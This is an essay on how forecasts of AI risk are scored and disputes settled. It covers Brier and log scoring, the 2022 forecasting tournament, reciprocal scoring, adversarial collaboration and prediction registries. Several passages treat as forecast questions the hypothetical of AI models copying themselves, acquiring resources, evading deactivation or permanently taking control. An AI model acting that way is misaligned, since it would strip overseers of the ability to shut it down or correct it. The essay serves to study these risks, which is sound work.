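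The Brier and log scores treat very small probabilities differently. Suppose one person gives an event a chance of 1 in 10,000, another gives it 1 in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.9998 and 0.999998, but their log penalties are 13.3 and 19.9 bits. Karger and colleagues prefer the log rule for threats to humanity's survival for this reason. The log rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, and no later scores can offset it, whereas a bad Brier score matters less as good ones accumulate.

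Some scholars would go further and penalise forecasters more for underestimating a catastrophe than for overestimating one, since underestimating does more harm. But this would reward forecasters for exaggerating the risk. If the organisers multiplied the penalty for missing a catastrophe by ten, a forecaster who believed the risk was 1% would get the best expected score by reporting about 9%, which would mislead anyone who took it at face value. Karger and colleagues would keep the rule symmetrical and let policy-makers weigh the harms once they have honest estimates, which seems right.

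The proof assumes that forecasters are neutral about risk, meaning that they care only about their average score (Lehmann 2024, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*). A cautious person may shade answers towards 50% to avoid the worst scores, and a contest that rewards only the winner encourages people to exaggerate, because moderate forecasters rarely finish first. Scores on different sets of questions are also hard to compare, because anyone can get a Brier score near zero by forecasting near-certain events such as sunrises.

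### A gold medal scored two ways

In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. The experts' figure was close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet against Yudkowsky. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, since AI won gold | 0.955 | 0.835 |
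| Log penalty, since AI won gold | 5.4 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Brier score if it had not | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Log penalty if it had not | 0.03 bits | 0.13 bits |

Both groups scored much worse than a 50% forecast, which would have received a Brier penalty of 0.25 and a log penalty of one bit. The experts gave the medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so their log penalty was 1.9 bits smaller. If this were the only evidence, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now put about 79% on the experts.

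A single surprise isn't much evidence by itself. Someone who is perfectly calibrated and says 2.3% on many unrelated questions should expect to be surprised about once in 43 of them, and a critic who looked for that surprise would find it. Judging either group fairly requires looking at its other answers, including those that turned out as expected.

### Grading the 2022 tournament

Both forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They answered 172 questions, some due within two years and some about 2100. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers wanted to know whether participants who disagreed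 could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant one.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. The setting may be partly to blame. One participant remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning by then, and another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people are also less restrained when their forecasts won't be checked for a long time. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried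 everyone else was. Somebody who expects the danger to arrive with superintelligence in the 2040s could sincerely make calm forecasts for 2024, but it is harder to explain their misjudgment of other people's views that way.

By mid-2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved, and the last column gives the bits the experts gained.

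| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four results weren't independent, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected and this one surprise pushed up every row of the table. If the results had been independent, the experts would have gained six bits, or odds of about 65 to 1. The true gain is probably much smaller, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how strongly each group thought the results were linked.

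The experts' lead disappeared once other subjects were included. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experts did better on AI and worse on hydrogen, which could also be because specialists are hopeful about their own field.

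Individual participants generally did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the recent trend. They did easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the 3rd percentile among the participants. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and it did not beat the trend algorithm.

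The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. Someone who always forecasts "no nuclear explosion" will score very well until one occurs, so a good average score on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster would foresee a disaster.

The organisers also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. For every risk, the correlation between the two was close to zero and not statistically significant. Each person's score covered carbon capture and bioweapons as well as AI, so it is a blunt measure of how well that person understands AI. But the overall scores don't support a sceptic's claim that the best forecasters aren't worried, or a pessimist's claim that the people who saw AI coming are.

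### What a safe century would show

Waiting will not settle the disagreement either. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The next table gives each group's median forecasts. The AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote them up with the institute. The last two columns show how many bits one group would gain on the other.

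| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' gain if it doesn't happen | Experts' gain if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 0.07 | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 0.04 | 3.0 |

The experts' median probability of extinction by AI is eight times the superforecasters'. If people are still here in 2101, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should raise their weight on the superforecasters from 50% to 50.7%.

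Wider disagreements are not much easier to settle. Two groups in a later study gave median probabilities of 20% and 0.12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. If no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 20% loses log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 bits, while a sceptic who said 0.12% loses almost nothing. An onlooker who began with 50% confidence in the sceptic would then have 56%. The odds in the sceptic's favour would pass 20 to 1 only after fourteen independent cases like this, all ending without a catastrophe.

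Asking the question every year doesn't help. A 20% risk spread evenly over 74 years is about 0.3% a year, so each safe year lowers the pessimist's score by around 0.004 bits, and the 74 years add up to the same 0.32 bits. The tournament's next batch of questions falls due in 2030, including whether AI has caused human extinction by then. The experts put the probability at 0.02% and the superforecasters at 0.0001%, so survival will put the superforecasters ahead by 0.0003 bits. Another question due in 2030, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, will separate their scores more. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%, so the experts gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters if he has. That result would reflect their forecasts of when AGI arrives, not of whether AI kills anyone.

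The tiny numbers themselves may also be unreliable. In a survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for odds, alongside examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. Changing the form of the question moved the answer by a factor of 750,000, yet if we survive, the scores for these two answers will differ by 0.07 bits. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, which is plausible, but a reader of the institute's announcement replied that even a much weaker effect could shift their estimates a thousandfold. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events. Rodriguez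 and Harris (2024) published the interview as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

Another weakness of the experts' medians is that the experts who stayed for months of debate may not be typical of their profession. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement much concerned with such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

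A promise to score people after the event can even reward the wrong answer. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. The adviser gets nothing if the firm goes bankrupt, so he does best by saying zero. The Brier score has the same problem. When the disaster wipes out the scorekeepers, the term *q*(1 − *p*)² vanishes from the expected score, leaving (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0 whatever the forecaster believes.

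A scoring rule can stay proper even when payment is delayed or uncertain. The organisers need to check only some of the answers, as long as every answer has some chance of being checked and that chance doesn't depend on the outcome. For example, they could ask scientists whether ten published findings would hold up, repeat one study chosen at random, and still reward honest answers. Forecasts of extinction don't meet this condition, because nobody would be left to check them if extinction happened.

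### Paying people to predict each other

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score people before the truth is known. Lehmann reviews more than 25 such schemes and does not yet recommend any for science, policy or business, because there is little evidence that they work and most are too complicated to explain to participants.

In reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Tetlock and others developed, organisers randomly divide strong forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. They can grade these predictions as soon as everyone has answered, even when the question is about 2100. If each team believes the other is careful and honest, its best guess at the other's answer is its own best guess at the truth.

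The main test had 1,284 people recruited online do ten forecasting tasks. Some got a fixed payment, some earned more for being close to the real outcome, and some earned more for predicting what a set of superforecasters had said. The group paid for predicting the superforecasters was clearly more accurate than the group with the fixed payment. It was slightly but not significantly less accurate than the group paid for being close to the outcome, and it spent as much time and consulted as many sources.

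That is a promising result for short-range questions, but Lehmann points out that the study didn't test the harder case, in which people predict the answers of others like themselves. Participants instead predicted the answers of superforecasters, whom the organisers had scored against reality, and might well have treated those answers as a stand-in for the truth. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent. The teams largely agreed, but the study couldn't show that they were right, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government didn't adopt.

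People agree more easily on what everyone knows. Lehmann gives the example of a game in which players earn points for labelling a picture the same way. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, an AI researcher who has seen alarming unpublished results might put the risk of catastrophe at 10% but expect the other team to say 1%. Under a squared penalty, the researcher then expects a penalty of 0.0081 for answering 10% and none for answering 1%. Reciprocal scoring reduces this problem by using a group's median, which may draw on more knowledge than any one member has, but a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will still score worse by reporting it.

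People can also learn to cheat. In an experiment on peer prediction, a related scheme that pays people for matching others' reports, players soon settled on false answers that paid better than the truth. A comparison group paid a flat fee was more honest. The game's simple signals and many rounds made cheating easy, and honesty took no effort, so the result may overstate the danger for a serious tournament.

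The most awkward weakness of reciprocal scoring is that two groups can be wrong together, and Karger and colleagues admit that teams that converge may only be sharing a misconception. On the Olympiad question, a superforecaster who correctly predicted that other superforecasters would say 2.3% would have earned a perfect reciprocal score, but three years later the 2.3% forecast received a Brier score of 0.955.

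The tournament used reciprocal scoring for all its questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted other people's forecasts more accurately gave lower probabilities of extinction. Among superforecasters, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.38% for the whole group and 0.088% for the fifth with the best reciprocal scores. Among AI experts, it was 3% for the whole group and 0.24% for the best fifth, though that fifth was only five people.

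If skill at predicting other people's opinions carried over to predicting the future, these figures would favour the sceptics. Some evidence suggests that it does in the short run but, as Hadshar says, there is too little to tell whether it does over decades. Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have spent years discussing forecasts, so their advantage may come from knowing one another's habits. Accuracy on real events also turned out to be unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk, which is another reason not to rely on the pattern.

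### Twenty-three per cent of what?

Another substitute is to have a panel decide, years later, what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this method for some questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey it began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

One question in the first report described three futures for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems on its own. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute announced that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

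But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Forecasters with quite different beliefs about AI can give the same answer to the survey's question, as three invented panellists show.

| Panellist | Chance of rapid progress | Panel members choosing "rapid" if it happens | Panel members choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Best answer |
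|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| Dev | 24% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Erin | 0% | – | 24% | 24% |

Clara's answer is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. Only Dev, who trusts the panel completely, gives a vote share equal to his probability. Erin is certain that rapid progress won't happen and has a low opinion of her colleagues.

These are the best answers because the institute grades them by squared error, which rewards people for stating the average of what they expect. If it graded by absolute error, the best answer would be the median, and Clara would do best to say 10%, Dev 0% and Erin 24%. Few people filling in a long survey will work this out. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to answering as if the question had asked for a plain probability.

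Critics raised the matter within days of the report's publication in November 2025, and the institute corrected the text by early December. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most resembles the rapid scenario. The institute also accepted a separate criticism, that a scenario can be the "best match" without having come true. There was no option below "slow", so someone who expected AI to achieve even less would have had to choose "slow".

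The new wording is accurate, but it can't fix the existing answers, because nobody knows which question each respondent had in mind. The problem affected only one of 18 questions, though that was one of the few about AI progress as a whole. The institute had a good reason for asking about votes, because people will probably disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives a definite result. One critic suggested keeping the vote but adding two plainer questions, which would ask how likely rapid progress is and how many panellists would recognise it if it happened. The organisers could never score the first answer, but readers could then tell a respondent's forecast about AI from their opinion of the panel.

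A summary can also mislead when everyone has understood the question. In February 2026 the institute's blog called superforecasters the most "bullish" group of forecasters on AI, because their median forecast was that AI would beat superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench in 2028, against 2030 for experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the blog had left out a passage from the full report, in which many respondents doubted that the milestone would mean much. The human score to beat dates from 2024, and many questions concern weather, sport and share prices. Several AI systems also get a fresh attempt every fortnight, so one might pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the point, but anyone can check the passage in the full report.

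The panel's most clear-cut questions can be settled without a vote. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts said at least 81%, and the most sceptical quarter said 30% or less. If AI does help by then, an expert who said 81% will score 1.4 bits more than one who said 30%. If it doesn't, the expert who said 30% will score 1.9 bits more. Even the smaller of these gaps is more than four times the gap between a pessimist at 20% and a confident sceptic if the world reached 2100 safely.

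## Can opponents agree in advance on what would change their minds?

Few participants in the 2022 tournament persuaded one another, so in 2023 the organisers paid a small group of sceptics and a small group of people worried about AI to look together for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger question. In this method, called adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on the test, the judge and the meaning of each possible result before anyone sees a result.

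### Fifteen extra IQ points

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the method, traces it in *Adversarial Collaboration* to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in an effect they were both studying. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the experiment produced that result, she would find a reason within minutes why it fitted her theory. He did the same when she tested his view. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because each of them became that much cleverer when they had an unwelcome result to explain.

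Kahneman thought both of them were sincere. Before a test, people find it hard to see how their theory could produce a result that seems to contradict it, so they concede that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can find a small change to the theory that would have produced it. A forecaster may therefore be sincere both in accepting a test of AI for 2030 and in rejecting it in 2031.

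The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania asks opponents to describe each other's positions in terms both accept, to design a test that both consider fair and capable of changing their minds, and to publish the result together whoever it favours. Opponents can also appoint an arbiter, as Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig did. According to the Alignment Forum's *Adversarial collaboration*, they disagreed about why people often rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Kahneman blamed a mental shortcut, while Hertwig thought people were misreading the word "and". Neither entirely trusted the other, so they chose Barbara Mellers, whom both trusted, as arbiter.

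Under their published protocol, the arbiter records what each side predicted. Both sides must accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment afterwards. A loser who thinks of an excuse then has to turn it into a new prediction.

Adversarial collaborations rarely produce a convert. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the opponent. Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again, though the survey reached only people who had finished a project or nearly finished one. Kahneman expected few converts. He thought the benefit was mostly to onlookers, who can see that a theory is being defended only with excuses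 long before its author does.

Most of these scholars could at least collect data. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*, tested three rival hypotheses about politics and stubbornness on 6,181 people. Opponents who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity cannot run such an experiment. Agreeing on a test can be a problem even where experiments are possible. Consciousness researchers warn in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* that if every theory must make a prediction about the same test, the test may end up peripheral to all of them. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same trouble when they moved from predictions about world economic output to one about an AI winning a mathematics medal.

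### Eleven against eleven

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its collaboration in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. Each had put the chance of extinction by AI at under 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

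The opponents disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then suggest cruxes. The sceptics also read the case for worrying about AI and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 into questions that participants forecast in about ten minutes each, and four into questions that participants studied for about an hour.

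The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. But the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it is doubtful that they moved towards their opponents. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. Those three would probably have lowered their forecasts without the project.

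### How to measure a crux

A good crux must be reasonably likely to go either way, and its answer must matter to the larger question. The organisers combined these requirements in a measure called value of information, which is how much someone expects learning the answer to improve their score on the larger question.

In one example, a participant gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% comes to 20%.

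At 20%, she expects a log penalty of 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.722 bits. Her expected penalty would be 0.855 bits at 28% and 0.627 bits at 15.7%. She has a 35% chance of moving to 28% and a 65% chance of moving to 15.7%, so she expects an average penalty of 0.35 × 0.855 + 0.65 × 0.627 = 0.707 bits after learning the answer. The question is worth the difference, 0.015 bits. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth the full 0.722 bits, so the question is worth about 2% as much, which was a high score for the project.

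Dramatic events score badly as test questions if people consider them unlikely. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic would raise the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics put the chance of this at around 0.2%, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. A consistent sceptic at 0.1% also can't think there is more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%, since otherwise their forecast should already be higher.

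Value of discrimination applies the same idea to a pair of people, and measures how much closer they expect the answer to a question to bring their forecasts. Suppose one person gives extinction by AI a 1% chance and another gives it 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely that transformation is, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. By the end of 2030 they would agree almost completely, whether or not it had happened. The organisers hoped to find questions like this one.

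### The best question they found

The strongest crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question was expected to bring the two closer than any other question.

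Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic (alias Blake) who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant (alias Yael) who put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluator found the dangerous abilities, Blake's forecast would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If it didn't, their forecasts would fall to 0.196% and 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the organisers averaged to about 22%. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points.

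One of the best questions that 22 people found in eight weeks was expected to close the gap by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues put it at 1.2 points, apparently because they calculated a 5.35% reduction on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap. Most of the narrowing would come from the concerned participants lowering their estimates of the risk slightly if the evaluator found nothing, rather than from both sides moving toward the middle.

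The table shows this question beside four others. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent.

| By 2030 | Sceptics' chance of a yes | Sceptics' risk of catastrophe if yes / if no | Concerned group's chance of a yes | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds the three dangerous abilities | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
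| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 80% | 21% / 21% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |

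The row on testing shows that a question can sharply divide two groups without being a crux. One group will outscore the other by at least two bits when the answer is known, but the median member of each group would not change their forecast of catastrophe.

On any ordinary reading, AI has already settled the question in the last row by solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The sceptics gave this outcome twice the probability that the concerned group did, so they gain one bit. It should barely affect either group's view of catastrophe, and the concerned participants had said it would make them slightly less worried.

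The question about evaluators can be answered "yes" at any time, but it can't be answered "no" until 31 December 2030. A "yes" might well lead to arguments about wording. One sceptic, James, pointed out that the abilities might exist in a "Yes, but only barely" form, and that a model could have them without ever using them. A concerned participant, Wesley, said that his forecast varied massively with what counted as resisting shutdown. A model that restarts a crashed copy of itself arguably evades deactivation, but so does one that breaks into guarded data centres and hides there. The organisers could have set a harder test in advance, such as requiring a model to earn the money to rent its own servers, copy itself there and keep running for a week while a team of engineers tried to shut it down.

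The participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some of the concerned participants would be more worried because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than they expected, while others would be less worried because the evaluators had evidently caught it in time.

### Where the two groups agreed

The groups disagreed less about AI's abilities than their forecasts of catastrophe suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They also gave similar chances that AI would cause at least one of a list of terrible outcomes within a thousand years, at 30% and 40%. The list covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

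| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not before 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Although the totals were similar, the concerned participants thought that humanity would probably be safe if it got through this century, while the sceptics expected most of the danger later. Asked when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics argued that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They gave that last possibility a 20% chance, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

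The 7.6% in the first row deserves more attention than the thousand-year totals, because nobody alive will be able to check those. It is about sixty times the sceptics' forecast of existential catastrophe for the same period. The sceptics thought it fairly plausible that AI would do enormous harm this century, but very implausible that it would kill nearly everyone. Several of them objected to the label "sceptic" for this reason, and one said that a 1% risk was a high risk.

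### Why eighty hours changed so little

Misunderstanding between the two sides is probably not the explanation. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other would have done. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed one exception. The first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive, was missing from the sceptics' version.

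The sceptics' main argument is the reverse, that many things must go wrong for everyone to die. Suppose two people agree on four independent safeguards, each with a 70% chance of holding. If all four must fail before everyone dies, the risk is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If a single failure is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The two could therefore agree about every safeguard and still disagree as much as the groups did. They would do better to argue about whether one failure is enough than about how good any particular safeguard is, though it is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would settle the first question.

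Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future. One reader of the summary suggested that people who predict something unprecedented have to argue from theory because the historical record favours the other side, so their choice of argument is little evidence of their temperament. Another replied that the concerned participants' argument was still weak, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records.

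That is a fair point against near certainty, but forecasters earn those records mostly on questions that resolve within two years. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI's progress, so their judgement on the subject in dispute was poor, even if it is good in general.

Forecasters seem to give their peers' opinions a lot of weight. For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether their own peers would change their minds. The sceptics would become much more worried if superforecasters did. The concerned participants would become far less worried if three of five alignment researchers, among them Christiano and Soares, halved their estimates. Most sceptics would ignore the researchers. One of them, Gus, said that if people who think so differently from him don't convince him now, he isn't sure that their changing their minds later should. For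 the median pair, learning whether the researchers had halved their estimates would widen the disagreement by about 10% on the logarithmic scale.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated their peers' opinions as a sign that good evidence had turned up, which would be reasonable. Kahneman took the bleaker view that people believe what those they love and trust believe, and find the reasons afterwards. The study can't distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a group whose members all wait for one another will change its mind slowly.

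The questions may also have been weak. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if deadly and escalating AI incidents occurred. After an hour on a similar question, the answer was 17%, lower than the forecast if no such incidents occurred. If longer thought can reverse whether an event raises or lowers a forecast, the question is a poor guide to what would persuade people. Participants were also bad at predicting their own reactions. The concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but some of them lowered their forecasts substantially during the project because of political attention to AI.

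### Who took part, and what counted as a catastrophe

The organisers chose people for disagreeing strongly, so the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the concerned participants. Most of the sceptics were general forecasters and all of the concerned were specialists, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement was about AI and how much came from the difference in profession. With only 22 participants, most of the questions could easily have been ranked differently.

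The definition of catastrophe also left out much of what people fear. If AI permanently took control of the world but kept two million people alive in a productive economy, the answer to the main question would be "no". One concerned participant lowered his forecast partly because he had come to think such a takeover more likely than extinction. These figures are therefore not comparable with a p(doom) that includes permanent disempowerment. A judge would also need to wait a million years to apply the part of the definition about collapse.

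### An hour at Harvard

A skilled speaker can change minds much faster than this. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and answered questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

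People's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 29 raised them and six lowered them. Among the 15 who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. People also became more confident in their answers.

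Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. They compared an even chance of moving up or down with a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, a figure they took from the data itself. This ratio is good evidence that the audience moved, but not that it moved towards the truth. Someone who thinks Soares is right and someone who thinks he is merely persuasive would both have expected the rise, so the likelihood ratio between those two views is about 1. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. An equally good talk by an optimist might have moved them the other way.

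### What the joint statement left undone

Opponents can also write down what they agree on, as Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI 2027 team did in a joint article in November 2025. A shared forecast, such as their prediction that AI will keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, puts both camps' reputations at risk, but it can't help anyone choose between them.

The two camps also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if "strong AGI" arrived, which could be more useful. If they differ mainly about how soon that will happen, its arrival is close to the ideal crux, like the transformed economy in the example above. They would still need a test of what strong AGI can do. For instance, they might agree that AI must run 50 randomly chosen small businesses for a year without human help and at least match their previous profits. Each camp would then give its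 probability of a pass by the end of 2029, write down what it would conclude from a pass and from a fail, and leave its answers with an arbiter.

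## Do public records of predictions hold forecasters to their word?

Most people who make forecasts about AI never agree on a test with an opponent, but anyone can publish what a forecaster said, with the date, and grade it later. This record, called a prediction registry, makes it harder to misremember a failed forecast. How well it works depends largely on who wrote the question and who decides the answer.

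| Kind of record | Who writes the question | Who decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, a site where people trade with play money | Any user | Usually the same user |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site without trading | Users, with moderators checking the wording | Staff and moderators |
| Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money | The company | The company, though disputes at Polymarket go to a vote |
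| Long Bets, a site for public wagers | The two bettors | The foundation that runs the site |
| Surveys | The organisers | The organisers |
| Self-graded lists | The forecaster | The forecaster |
| Third-party ledgers | The keeper of the ledger, from the forecaster's words | The keeper, sometimes with help from AI |

The first wager on Long Bets, from 2002, was about AI. Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The money goes to charity whoever loses.

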